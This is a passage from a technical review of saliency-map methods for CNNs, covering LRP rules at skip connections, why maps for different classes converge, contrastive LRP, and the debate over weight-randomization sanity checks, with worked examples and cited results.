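Rounding also breaks the conservation property in the paper's title, because the rounded relevance values no longer add up to the predicted probability from which the propagation starts. Before rounding, the total relevance at the input, the first block and the last block matched this probability in Otsuki and colleagues' test on 100 ImageNet images.

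They counted 311 of the method's 1,000 ImageNet maps as failures because they scored no higher than Grad-CAM's average. This criterion is strict, since many of Grad-CAM's own maps must also fall below that average. Among the 100 worst maps, 40 highlighted too small an area, 35 the wrong area and 25 too large an area.

### Where the grid comes from

Otsuki and colleagues noticed that equal division spread relevance into the background, and that absolute division reduced this spread but left a grid pattern in the maps. They deferred explaining the pattern to future work. The three projections that shrink the feature map probably cause much of it.

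Such a projection uses only every other row and column, or one activation in four. On the way back, relevance can return only to those activations, so the skip path produces a regular pattern of dots with zeros between them. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the three projections produce dots 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart.

The identity paths in the blocks below preserve the grid of dots because they have no weights and return each value to exactly the position it came from. On the main path, the 3 × 3 convolution spreads relevance over neighbouring positions. The more relevance a rule assigns to the skip paths, the clearer the dots should be. If the identity paths usually carry larger activations than the main paths, absolute division will assign them more relevance, which would explain both the grid and the reduced spread.

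How far the main path fills the gaps depends on the version of ResNet. The torchvision version shrinks the grid in the 3 × 3 convolution, whereas the original shrinks it in the preceding 1 × 1 convolution, as noted in a comment in *copy_resnet_wrap_poolnconv_v6.py*. In the torchvision version, the main path reads every position. Away from the borders, each position feeds one, two or four output positions, and the projection reads those that feed only one.

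In the original version, both paths use the same quarter of the positions, so the other activations at this layer have no effect on the score. The grid is therefore correct at this layer, and a rule that filled the gaps would assign relevance to activations that had no effect. Pixels in the gaps can still affect the score, because earlier convolutions have already mixed neighbouring pixels.

The grid also makes the low deletion score harder to interpret. With relevance on all skip paths, switching from equal to absolute division halved the deletion score from 0.036 to 0.018, but introduced the grid. Black dots at regular intervals are an especially unusual input, so part of the improvement may come from the pattern rather than greater faithfulness.

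### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, encountered similar artifacts with a rule that avoids dividing by small sums. Apart from another scaling factor that depends on the number of connections, the rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{M_j}\, a_i w_{ij}\, R_j ,$$

where $M_j$ is the number of inputs to neuron $j$. For the earlier neuron with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 1 and −1, a relevance of 1 becomes 1.5 and −1. If the second input rises to 2.9, the rule gives 1.5 and −1.45, whereas the z-rule gives 30 and −29.

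Nyiri and Gibaru state that the rule conserves relevance up to a constant factor, but this is true only of the total. If two neurons have equal relevance and the same number of inputs, but one's contributions add up to 1 and the other's add up to 3, the second passes down three times as much relevance as the first. Rescaling the layer can restore its total but not the balance between the neurons.

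At a skip connection, an identity path returns relevance unchanged, while the main path multiplies it by weights and activations and divides it by the number of inputs in each of three convolutions. The two results can differ greatly in size, and adding them without adjustment produced visible artifacts. Nyiri and Gibaru also blame the artifacts on upsampling, which returns relevance from the smaller grid to the larger one on the skip path.

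Their remedy is to rescale each path so that its total relevance is the same at the beginning of the block as at the end:

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{skip}}\, \frac{T_{\text{end}}^{\text{skip}}}{T_{\text{start}}^{\text{skip}}} + R_i^{\text{main}}\, \frac{T_{\text{end}}^{\text{main}}}{T_{\text{start}}^{\text{main}}} .$$

Here $R_i^{\text{skip}}$ and $R_i^{\text{main}}$ are the relevances that reach input $i$ along the two paths, and each $T$ is a path's total relevance at the start or end of the block. If both paths begin the backward pass with the same relevance, as the paper's description of the identity path suggests, they also end it with equal totals. This divides the block's total relevance equally, apart from a factor of 2.

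The rescaling can stop one path from dominating the other, but it can't fill the gaps between the dots, because it multiplies every value on a path by the same number. It also brings back division by small sums, which Nyiri and Gibaru acknowledge as an exception in their abstract. Suppose the relevance values at the start of the main path are 5 and −4.9, and the total at the end is 1. The starting values sum to 0.1, so the formula multiplies them by 10, giving 50 and −49. If they were 4.9 and −5 instead, their sum would be negative, and the formula would reverse the sign of every value in that path's map.

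Nyiri and Gibaru tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on 2,000 images, two from each category of Synthetic ImageNet-1K. They kept a given percentage of pixels with the largest absolute relevance, set the rest to zero and measured how often the network still chose its original category. Their method did better than the αβ-rule, the only alternative in the comparison. They had excluded the ε-rule because it caused numerical overflow unless ε was greater than 1, and the γ-rule because its maps were very poor.

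Those failures may come from the formulas they used. Their ε-rule always adds a positive ε to the denominator, whereas Zennit by default gives ε the same sign as the sum. With ε = 0.01 and a sum of −0.0101, adding ε leaves a denominator of −0.0001, about a hundred times smaller in magnitude. A plain ReLU network mostly avoids this case, because a neuron with a negative sum is inactive and has no relevance. In a ResNet, the last convolution on the main path can have a negative output and still receive relevance.

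The γ-rule has a related problem when a neuron's contributions have a negative sum, because increasing the positive contributions can bring the denominator to zero. At γ = 0.25, the setting Nyiri and Gibaru used for other networks, contributions of 2 and −2.5 become 2.5 and −2.5, which sum to zero. When the original sum is positive, the increase only moves the denominator further from zero.

The comparison with the αβ-rule also favored the new method. It tested two settings of the rule. One used the original plus-sign form and weighted positive and negative contributions by 0.5 each. This gives positive relevance to evidence against the class, so the inputs of the neuron in the worked example would receive 0.5 each. The other setting was α2β1. The comparison included neither the z+ rule alone nor a composite, although Pahde and colleagues had tested both on ResNet-50.

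Nyiri and Gibaru also compared the maps with object masks for 12 categories. In one example, using ResNet-50, 97% of the most relevant fifth of the pixels lay inside the mask, compared with 58% under the αβ-rule with weights of 0.5. In another example, the average distance from the mask was nearly the same for both methods, 0.0203 and 0.0219. All the methods scored poorly against the masks for ice cream, which they attribute to the network using other things in the picture.

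## Why do maps for different classes look the same?

LRP has problems at normalization layers and skip connections because its rules were not written for them. Class insensitivity, in which maps for different classes of the same image are nearly identical, also occurs in plain networks like VGG-16, where every rule applies without adjustment.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested pretrained VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet (an eight-layer network much like CaffeNet). They used the bounded-pixel rule in the first layer and the z+ rule everywhere else. For each photograph they made four maps: one for each of the three highest-scoring classes, and one for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. In each network, the four maps were almost the same. When a photograph contained a zebra and an elephant, VGG-16's maps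 for "zebra" and "African elephant" each covered both animals.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) had already shown this problem in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, where a GoogLeNet map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra.

Gu and colleagues attributed the similarity to the ReLUs and max-pooling layers. The image alone determines which neurons the ReLUs switch off and which inputs the max-pooling layers pass on, so the same neurons receive relevance for every class.

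That is true, but it doesn't explain why the neurons that receive relevance get nearly the same amounts for different classes. The z-rule works with the same inactive neurons and pooling winners, but its maps vary with the class. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, ranked the pixels of 50 photographs by absolute relevance for VGG-16's two highest-scoring classes. The rank correlation between the two maps was 1.00 under the z+ rule and 0.76 under the z-rule.

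### A product of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues traced the problem to the z+ rule itself. The shares that the rule assigns in layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l^+$, with one column for each neuron in the layer above. The entries of a column are the fractions of its relevance that the neuron hands to each input. None is negative, and they add up to 1 if the bias takes no share. With $r_n$ for the relevance at the output, the map is

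$$r_0 = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, r_n .$$

Choosing a class to explain means choosing one column of the last matrix, $Z_n^+$. All the other matrices stay the same.

Each multiplication by a non-negative matrix averages. The columns of $Z_1^+ Z_2^+$ are weighted averages of the columns of $Z_1^+$, so they lie between them and usually closer together. As more layers join the product, its columns crowd around one direction $c$. If they all reach it, the product has rank one, which means that it has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$ for some vector $\gamma$. For any relevance vector $v$ from above,

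$$(c\,\gamma^\top)\, v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c .$$

Because the factor $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number, later layers and the choice of class can change only the map's strength and possibly its sign. Researchers usually rescale maps before looking at them, which hides differences in strength.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same backward pass as a random walk. A walker starts at an output neuron and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next neuron with a probability equal to its share of the relevance. A pixel's relevance is the probability that the walker ends there. After enough steps, that probability hardly depends on where the walk began, which helps explain why maps for different classes look the same.

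Sixt and colleagues prove a theorem about an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that are bounded in size and approach a limit. The product of these matrices converges to a rank-one matrix unless the limit has a zero column or two orthogonal columns. Because the entries are non-negative, two columns are orthogonal exactly when their neurons assign relevance to none of the same inputs. The proof shows that the largest angle between any two columns of the product never grows, and that it shrinks to zero outside the excluded cases.

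The theorem predicts convergence as layers are added, but not how close a network with a finite number of layers gets. To estimate how fast convergence happens, Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of matrices with the same channel counts as VGG-16. Random non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, reaching a single direction to within rounding error after seven multiplications. But the simulation treated every 3 × 3 convolution as a 1 × 1 convolution, so it ignored position in the image.

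The theorem applies less strongly to convolutional layers because their neurons take input only from nearby positions. The matrix of a fully connected layer meets the theorem's conditions. In a convolutional layer, two neurons far apart take their inputs from separate patches, so their columns in the matrix are orthogonal, a case the theorem doesn't cover. A 1 × 1 convolution never moves relevance to another position, so relevance can converge only among the channels at each position. Overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions do connect neighbouring positions, but relevance converges more slowly over the whole image.

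It need not be very slow. The last stage of ResNet-50 has a 7 × 7 grid of positions, and three 3 × 3 convolutions are enough to give opposite corners of a grid this size a shared input. In VGG-16, the three fully connected layers connect all positions before the backward pass reaches any convolution.

### The trade between insensitivity and noise

A network with two neurons in every layer is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first neuron in each layer divides its relevance between the two neurons below in the shares (0.7, 0.3), and the second in the shares (0.4, 0.6). Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B with all its relevance on the second. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with the signed shares (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which the α2β1 rule assigns when a neuron has one positive and one negative contribution.

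| Layers passed | A, non-negative | B, non-negative | A, signed | B, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | (5, −4) | (−4, 5) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | (14, −13) | (−13, 14) |
| 5 | (0.57247, 0.42753) | (0.57004, 0.42996) | (122, −121) | (−121, 122) |

Non-negative shares multiply the gap between the two classes by 0.3 at each layer, so a gap of 1 falls to 0.0024 after five layers. The signed shares multiply it by 3, so it grows to 243. Every pair in the table adds up to 1, so checking conservation can't detect either problem. The signed maps distinguish the classes perfectly, but they consist of large positive and negative amounts that almost cancel, and a small change in any share would change the maps a lot.

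For two neurons with shares $(p, 1-p)$ and $(q, 1-q)$, each layer multiplies the gap by $p - q$. If the shares are non-negative, $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't grow. With negative shares it can grow, but it doesn't have to. For example, the shares (1.5, −0.5) and (1.1, −0.1) multiply the gap by 0.4 at every layer.

The α2β1 rule on a large network is closer to this last case. Gibaru and Nyiri tested a variant that also conserves relevance at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. They measured faithfulness on 200 photographs by blurring patches of 16 × 16 pixels, once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order, and taking the area between the two curves. A higher score is better, and a random map scored −0.001.

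| Rule on VGG-16 | Correlation between top two classes | Negative share of relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0.76 | 50% | 0.053 |
| α2β1 variant | 1.00 | 20% | 0.431 |
| z+ rule | 1.00 | 0% | 0.431 |

A network's two highest-scoring classes may be two breeds of dog, so their maps should agree to some extent, but a correlation that rounds to 1.00 is far too high. The faithfulness scores are just as troubling, because the two rules that ignore the class did about eight times as well as the one that responds to it. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that their measure rewards maps that cover the object, a weakness it shares with the early region-removal tests.

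In theory, α2β1 could be much noisier than this. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the total absolute relevance can reach $3^L$ times the output in a network whose longest path has $L$ steps, and the two-neuron example reaches this bound. For sixteen layers of weights, the bound is about 43 million times the output. On VGG-16, however, a negative share of 20% means that the total absolute relevance of the pixels was less than twice their net relevance. Each neuron in VGG-16 has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the positive and negative shares from many neurons partly cancel at the same input. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network whose hidden values take both signs, the variant amplified absolute relevance to a median of 21 times the output.

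*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* derives related limits on the positive relevance from the αβ-rule. After $t$ layers, it can total at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$ times the starting relevance, and for β = 0 it can't exceed the starting relevance. Neither limit depends on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients grows with them.

### Learned patterns and DeepLIFT

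PatternNet has no non-negative matrices, but it converges for a different reason. Sixt and colleagues rewrite the formula for a neuron's pattern as

$$a = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{w^\top \Sigma\, w},$$

where $w$ is the neuron's filter and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of its inputs. Multiplying a vector by a matrix and rescaling it is one step of power iteration, a standard procedure for finding the direction that the matrix stretches most. A single step already turns most vectors noticeably towards that direction.

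Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with variances 9 and 1. The filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their patterns are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), only about 13 degrees apart. PatternNet adds up such patterns, weighted by the signal from the layer above, so its result points along the first input almost regardless of the weighting. This is why VGG-16's patterns lean towards a single direction. In nearly every layer, their largest singular value was more than six times the second largest. Sixt and colleagues concede that PatternNet may be right to behave this way, since its purpose is to recover the signal in the data. This behaviour is harder to defend when the map is supposed to explain one class.

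In the example, PatternAttribution multiplies each neuron's filter by its pattern, entry by entry, and gets (0.9, 0.1) for both neurons, so they become indistinguishable. If the inputs are uncorrelated, these products are never negative, and the rank-one theorem would apply. But correlated inputs, such as those to a layer of VGG-16, can make some entries negative.

Sixt and colleagues measured the matrices because they found no mathematical result that would settle the general case. One direction dominated the products of filter and pattern much more than it did the filters alone. They also checked whether the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up, because the dominance builds up from layer to layer only if they do. The dominance increased between some layers for PatternAttribution but decreased for the plain weights. These measurements make convergence plausible on VGG-16 but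 don't prove it.

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT was the only modified backward pass in the study that did not converge. It compares the image with a reference, such as a blank or blurred image, and distributes the difference between their scores. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix at every linear layer. An input's positive relevance combines positive relevance arriving through positive weights with negative relevance arriving through negative weights.

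Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing to test whether it matters. Positive relevance then travelled only through positive weights, and negative relevance only through negative ones. This leaves two independent chains that both behave like non-negative products, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered method converged on VGG-16 about as fast as the z+ rule, so neither comparing the image with a reference nor keeping track of signs is enough to prevent convergence. The evidence from ResNet-50 is less clear because the altered method became numerically unstable in the first layers.

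The results of Sixt and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that negative relevance is crucial for avoiding convergence, because α2β1 passes on plenty of negative relevance and still converges.

### Measuring the convergence

Sixt and colleagues ran their tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using 200 validation images per network.

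They introduced a measure called cosine similarity convergence to track the convergence through a network. They replaced the relevance at some layer with two random vectors, propagated both downwards and computed the cosine of the angle between the results at each layer below. A value of 1 means that the results point in the same direction and the method has kept no information about how the starting vectors differed. They used five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths.

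Every method except the z-rule, DeepLIFT and α5β4 reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The z+ rule and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly but still exponentially. Convergence did not require a deep network, since the z+ rule's median similarity exceeded 0.999999 after only six layers of the small network. Raising α and β to 5 and 4 weakened convergence on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, and ResNet-50 still converged considerably.

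In convolutional layers, the measure compares the channels at one position at a time. A value near 1 therefore means that the mixture of channels at each position has become fixed, but relevance may still be distributed differently across the image for different classes. The measure could be close to 1 at every position even if the map for one class is brighter on the zebra and the map for the other is brighter on the elephant.

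The random-logit test uses structural similarity (SSIM) to compare the finished map for the correct class with the map for a class chosen at random. The converging methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8, with the same division on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues also used the z+ rule on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture. After they rescaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them came to 0.000371. The converging methods also tended to produce unchanged maps when random numbers replaced the weights of the later layers.

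Sixt and colleagues suggest that so few people noticed the problem because researchers can always blame the network for a strange map, as Bach and colleagues did with their two failures. Most ImageNet photographs also show a single kind of object, so a map that covers the most prominent thing usually covers the right one. Some applications may not be affected much. Sixt and colleagues argue that local low-level features can be enough for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, because the disease affects the whole brain and the scans contain little conflicting evidence.

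### Subtracting one class from another

If maps for two classes are nearly the same, subtracting one from the other should leave what is specific to each. Zhang and colleagues use this idea in Excitation Backprop. For "elephant", they create an artificial "non-elephant" output by reversing the signs of the elephant weights. They compute the shares for both outputs in the top layer and subtract one set from the other. They then pass the difference down with the z+ rule and set negative values in the result to zero. Because the backward pass is linear, this takes only one pass through the remaining layers.

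They tested it with the pointing game on networks fine-tuned for PASCAL VOC 2007. On the difficult images, where the target was small and at least one other category was present, the subtraction raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3% for GoogLeNet and from 55.1% to 66.8% for VGG-16. Because these images contain more than one category, unlike most ImageNet photographs, the gains are good evidence that the contrastive maps respond to the class. However, the maps are taken from an intermediate layer, so they don't pass through the lowest part of the network.

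The maps covered whole objects less well. When Zhang and colleagues used them to draw a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, the error rate rose from 38.7% to 57.0%. Subtraction removes whatever the class has in common with its opposite, which can include much of the animal's body.

Gu and colleagues extended the idea to the pixels and called it Contrastive LRP. One version uses reversed weights, as Excitation Backprop does. The other takes the class's score, distributes it evenly over all the other classes and subtracts the resulting map from the class's own. Both versions separated zebras from elephants, even in a picture with a herd of each. The subtraction breaks conservation, because the two maps have equal totals and their difference sums to zero before the negative values are removed.

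In their main numerical test, they covered a 9 × 9 patch at the most relevant pixel in each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded the average drop in the output for the correct class.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
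| Guided Backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On VGG-16, the improvement over ordinary LRP is small, and Guided Backprop does better than both contrastive versions. Gu and colleagues class Guided Backprop among the methods that do not distinguish classes, so a test on which it does well is a poor measure of class sensitivity.

In another experiment that fits the question better, they explained eight neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer for a photograph of a toyshop. Ordinary LRP gave eight nearly identical maps, while the contrastive maps for three of the neurons picked out a toy lion, a gorilla and a monkey. When they covered the patch a map had picked out, that map's neuron often lost more activation than any of the others. This checks whether a map is specific to its neuron, but they examined only one photograph in detail.

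Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting one class's map from another's does not remove the convergence. Consider a network with three neurons in each layer. Suppose the shares in every layer are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and classes A, B and C each start on one neuron. After one layer, A minus B is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2) and B minus C is (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), which are clearly different. After five layers, both differences are (0.0156, 0, −0.0156) to four decimal places. Subtraction removes the direction that all the maps approach, but the differences approach a second common direction, so a viewer would see the same picture for "A rather than B" and "B rather than C".

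Contrastive maps of photographs look better than this because convolutions preserve differences between positions for longer. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers. They also object that in composites that use the z-rule only in the fully connected layers, the class can change how bright each region is but not the details inside it.

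Given this objection, contrastive maps are still useful for showing which of two objects a class score depends on, but they are much less reliable for telling similar classes apart. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

Later work has changed what is subtracted. *EVO-LRP* (2025), which searches for good LRP settings with an evolutionary algorithm, subtracts the average map over all classes and presents the results as pictures. *Why Not Other Classes?* starts the backward pass from the softmax probability instead of the logit. In a linear backward pass, this amounts to subtracting the other classes' maps in proportion to their probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that all of that method's results are measured by the class probability. This measure favors a method that starts from the probability over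 one that starts from the logit.

### Scores or information?

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a competing explanation, that these maps show the input information a network used for its decision and don't score the inputs by importance. This explanation covers the z+ rule, Guided Backprop and RectGrad, which discards weak contributions during the backward pass. The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to Guided Backprop and RectGrad, because their matrices contain negative weights.

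The argument starts from a single hidden layer with many neurons whose weight vectors point evenly in all directions. For an image $x$, the ReLU leaves active only the neurons whose weight vectors lie within 90 degrees of $x$. A sum of these vectors with positive coefficients points close to the direction of $x$, because the parts perpendicular to $x$ cancel. With coefficients of both signs, as in the ordinary gradient, the sum can point anywhere. Zheng and colleagues prove that the map approaches the image itself if the weights are random, independent and evenly spread around zero, and there are enough neurons.

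A second theorem extends the idea to deeper networks. If a layer's weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, relevance that matches the layer's activations produces a map closer to the layer's input than random relevance would. A good match in one layer therefore helps produce a good match in the layer below, down to the pixels. The same reasoning would explain class insensitivity, since choosing another class changes only the coefficients at the top. However, Zheng and colleagues tested changes to the weights, not to the class.

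The two accounts differ on what damaging the top layers does to the maps. If the lower layers have converged to rank one, no change above them should affect the maps. Zheng and colleagues found that the maps of VGG-16 survived random weights but lost much of their content when most of the weights were set to zero. The zeroing experiment kept only 0.25% of the inputs in the fully connected layers.

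This is evidence against complete convergence over the whole image, but Sixt and colleagues had claimed such convergence only for fully connected layers. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs spread over a 7 × 7 grid. Keeping about 63 of them leaves some positions with little or no relevance. Convolutions that have converged only at each position would preserve those gaps. Deleting weights also creates the zero and orthogonal columns that the rank-one theorem excludes.

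The alignment account also has a weakness when applied to the z+ rule. Zheng and colleagues ignore the rule's normalization, arguing that everyone rescales the finished map. But the rule divides by a different sum at every neuron, and rescaling the whole map can't undo that. Gibaru and Nyiri give the exact factor as the fraction of a neuron's positive input left after subtracting its negative input.

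The theorems' conditions also fit untrained networks best. In pretrained VGG-16, the weight vectors are less orthogonal and vary more in length, and the maps resembled the image less than those of a random network. They kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches around it. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as the network discarding background that its higher layers don't use. If they are right, the maps are informative about the network, even though they reveal little about any one class.

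If a map contains the information behind a decision, the network should reach the same decision from the map alone. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Guided Backprop on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They rescaled each map, fed it back into the network, and compared the last layer's evidence for the class with the evidence from the original image. The evidence stayed close to the original for one group of images and changed considerably for another, which also had more classification errors. For the second group, either the map lacked something the network had used, or it was too different from the photographs the network was trained on.

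## Does a map that survives random weights fail as an explanation?

Choosing another class changes only the starting point of the backward pass. A more drastic check replaces trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this weight randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that if a map stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned in the randomized layers.

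### Randomizing from the top down

The experimenter computes a map for the trained network, then replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers and computes the map again for the same image and class. The experimenter then randomizes the layer below as well, and so on until no trained weights remain, measuring after each step how similar the new map is to the original. In a second version of the test, the experimenter randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others.

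For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They randomized it in 17 steps and included the constants of its batch normalization layers. They compared pairs of maps by structural similarity (SSIM), by the correlation between their histograms of edge directions, and by the rank correlation of their pixels, both with and without the signs of the relevance.

To check whether maps could look similar by chance, they also compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average SSIM was 0.00027, so chance does not explain a high similarity between two maps.

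Some methods produced much the same map with trained and random weights, and the maps looked like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explained this with a tiny network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The image affects the gradient at a pixel only by determining which of the nine neurons around that pixel are active. This pattern of active neurons stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient does too. A random filter can therefore produce a map that outlines the objects in a photograph.

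Adebayo and colleagues originally reported that randomization did not affect Guided Backprop. Sixt and colleagues got different maps and confirmed a bug in the original code, which had kept the maps of Guided Backprop and a related method identical even when the early layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues have since corrected the claim. Randomizing the higher layers still doesn't affect Guided Backprop's maps, but the maps become distorted once the lower layers are random. The insensitivity to the higher layers is the more damaging result, because the last layer computes the class scores.

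The original study says little about LRP. It tested only the ε-rule, and only on handwritten digits.

### LRP and PatternAttribution under the test

Sixt and colleagues ran the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with many more propagation methods. LRP with the z+ and αβ-rules, PatternAttribution, deconvolution, Guided Backprop and RectGrad all failed. On VGG-16, their maps kept an SSIM close to 1 even with some convolutional layers randomized. The maps from DeepLIFT and the gradient-based methods, which include the z-rule, changed clearly. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50 and in the test that explains a randomly chosen class.

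Randomizing the last layer did have one visible effect on some of the failing methods. It reversed the sign of the whole map with PatternAttribution and sometimes with the z+ rule. The z+ rule divides the class's logit into non-negative shares, so every pixel gets the logit's sign, and a random last layer gives a negative logit about half the time. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverted copy and reported the higher similarity. This is reasonable because a reversed sign shows only that the score is now negative, not which parts of the image made it negative.

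They also tested composites with the z-rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16 these maps changed, but mostly in how bright each region was, as with a change of class. The composite helped less on ResNet-50, because the average pooling before the single fully connected layer sends the same gradient to every position in the last convolutional layer.

### Two tests that disagree

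The most detailed reply is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). Five of its six authors had introduced LRP in 2015. All six accept that an explanation should depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized.

Two kinds of test can rank explanation methods differently. One experiment used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images. It replaced the 30 most relevant regions of each image with patches from a blurred copy and measured how far the class probability fell. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image is less unusual than one with random patches. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and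 integrated gradients. Under weight randomization, Guided Backprop and LRP did worse than these gradient methods.

Binder and colleagues concede that blurring is also an imperfect standard, because it too produces implausible images and other ways of altering a region give different results. Sixt and colleagues cite a test in which Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels and then retrained the network so that it could adapt to the gaps. Guided Backprop and integrated gradients did equally badly in that test, and both did worse than removing pixels at random. The advantage of Guided Backprop over gradient methods may therefore depend on how the experimenter removes the pixels.

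### Why noise gets the best score

One part of the reply concerns the similarity measure. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same position in two maps, SSIM has the form

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = L \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + C}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + C},$$

where $C$ is a small constant and the factor $L$ depends only on the means of the two patches and is 1 when they are equal. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the lowest possible value occurs at a covariance of zero. Random noise has zero expected covariance with everything, so it gets the best score.

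Suppose both patches have mean 0 and variance 1, so that $L = 1$, and let $C$ be 0.01. A method whose new map has a covariance of 0.5 with the old one gets an SSIM of 0.50. A method that ignores the network and draws fresh noise each time gets 0.005 and ranks first. Adebayo and colleagues had already shown this in their calibration, which they ran for another purpose.

Binder and colleagues prove the same result for two other measures, rank correlation and the mean squared difference between maps. Before computing the mean squared difference, they divide each map by its root mean square, because the usual division by the largest value lets a single extreme pixel rescale the whole map. Two unrelated maps with mean zero then have a mean squared difference of 2. In their experiments, the difference was close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients, as it would be for unrelated noise.

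Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, which would explain part of their success in the weight-randomization test. But the weights determine each gradient exactly, so new weights should produce a new gradient. Low similarity between the maps before and after randomization can come from this legitimate dependence or from noise that would make any two maps look unrelated, and the similarity score can't distinguish the two.

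### What should stay the same

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ contains the trained lower layers and $g$ contains the randomized layers above them. If $\phi$ does not respond to some part of the image, neither does the whole network, whatever the weights in $g$. That part should be irrelevant both before and after randomization.

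They illustrated this on VGG-16 by randomizing everything above layer 12 with five sets of random numbers. They computed the maps with the γ-rule in the convolutions and the z-rule in the fully connected layers. In both the original and the randomized maps, a lake surface, skin and grass received little relevance, while the outlines of a fish and of fingers remained visible. Maps that explained the total activation at layer 12 already had a similar pattern.

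Skip connections preserve even more of the network's output when a layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers in a ResNet-34 and found that, for three photographs, the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. When they randomized the last convolution in the final block, the LRP map hardly changed. They split the map into relevance that had passed through the skip path and relevance that had passed through the convolution. The skip-path part stayed practically the same, while the convolution part changed a lot but was weaker. Since the network's output had partly survived, a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

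Networks without skip connections can still preserve the influence of strong activations. Take a neuron with random weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero, and two groups of inputs, where every activation in the large group is at least $K$ times every activation in the small one. If the large group contributes a positive amount, the probability that the small group contributes at least as much is at most

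$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right),$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the sizes of the groups. For $K = 5$ and groups of equal size, this is about 6%. With nine times as many small activations it is 17%, and with a hundred times as many it is 35%. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from real activations in the three networks of their blurring experiment and found them to be low, partly because many activations in ResNet-50 are close to zero.

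When inputs feed only one neuron, gradient times input and the αβ-rule give more relevance to the inputs with larger positive contributions. Regions with strong activations should therefore tend to dominate the map even when the layers above are random. The proof covers only the single-neuron case, and Binder and colleagues rely on examples to show that whole networks behave the same way.

### What the reply rebuts

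These arguments rule out ranking methods by this test. A method can improve its score by adding noise, and a faithful method may have to keep part of its map after randomization. Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score should be used only as a yes/no check of whether randomization has any effect. By that standard, it means little in Sixt and colleagues' results that one failing method has a higher SSIM than another, or that DeepLIFT scores better than a method whose map changes only moderately.

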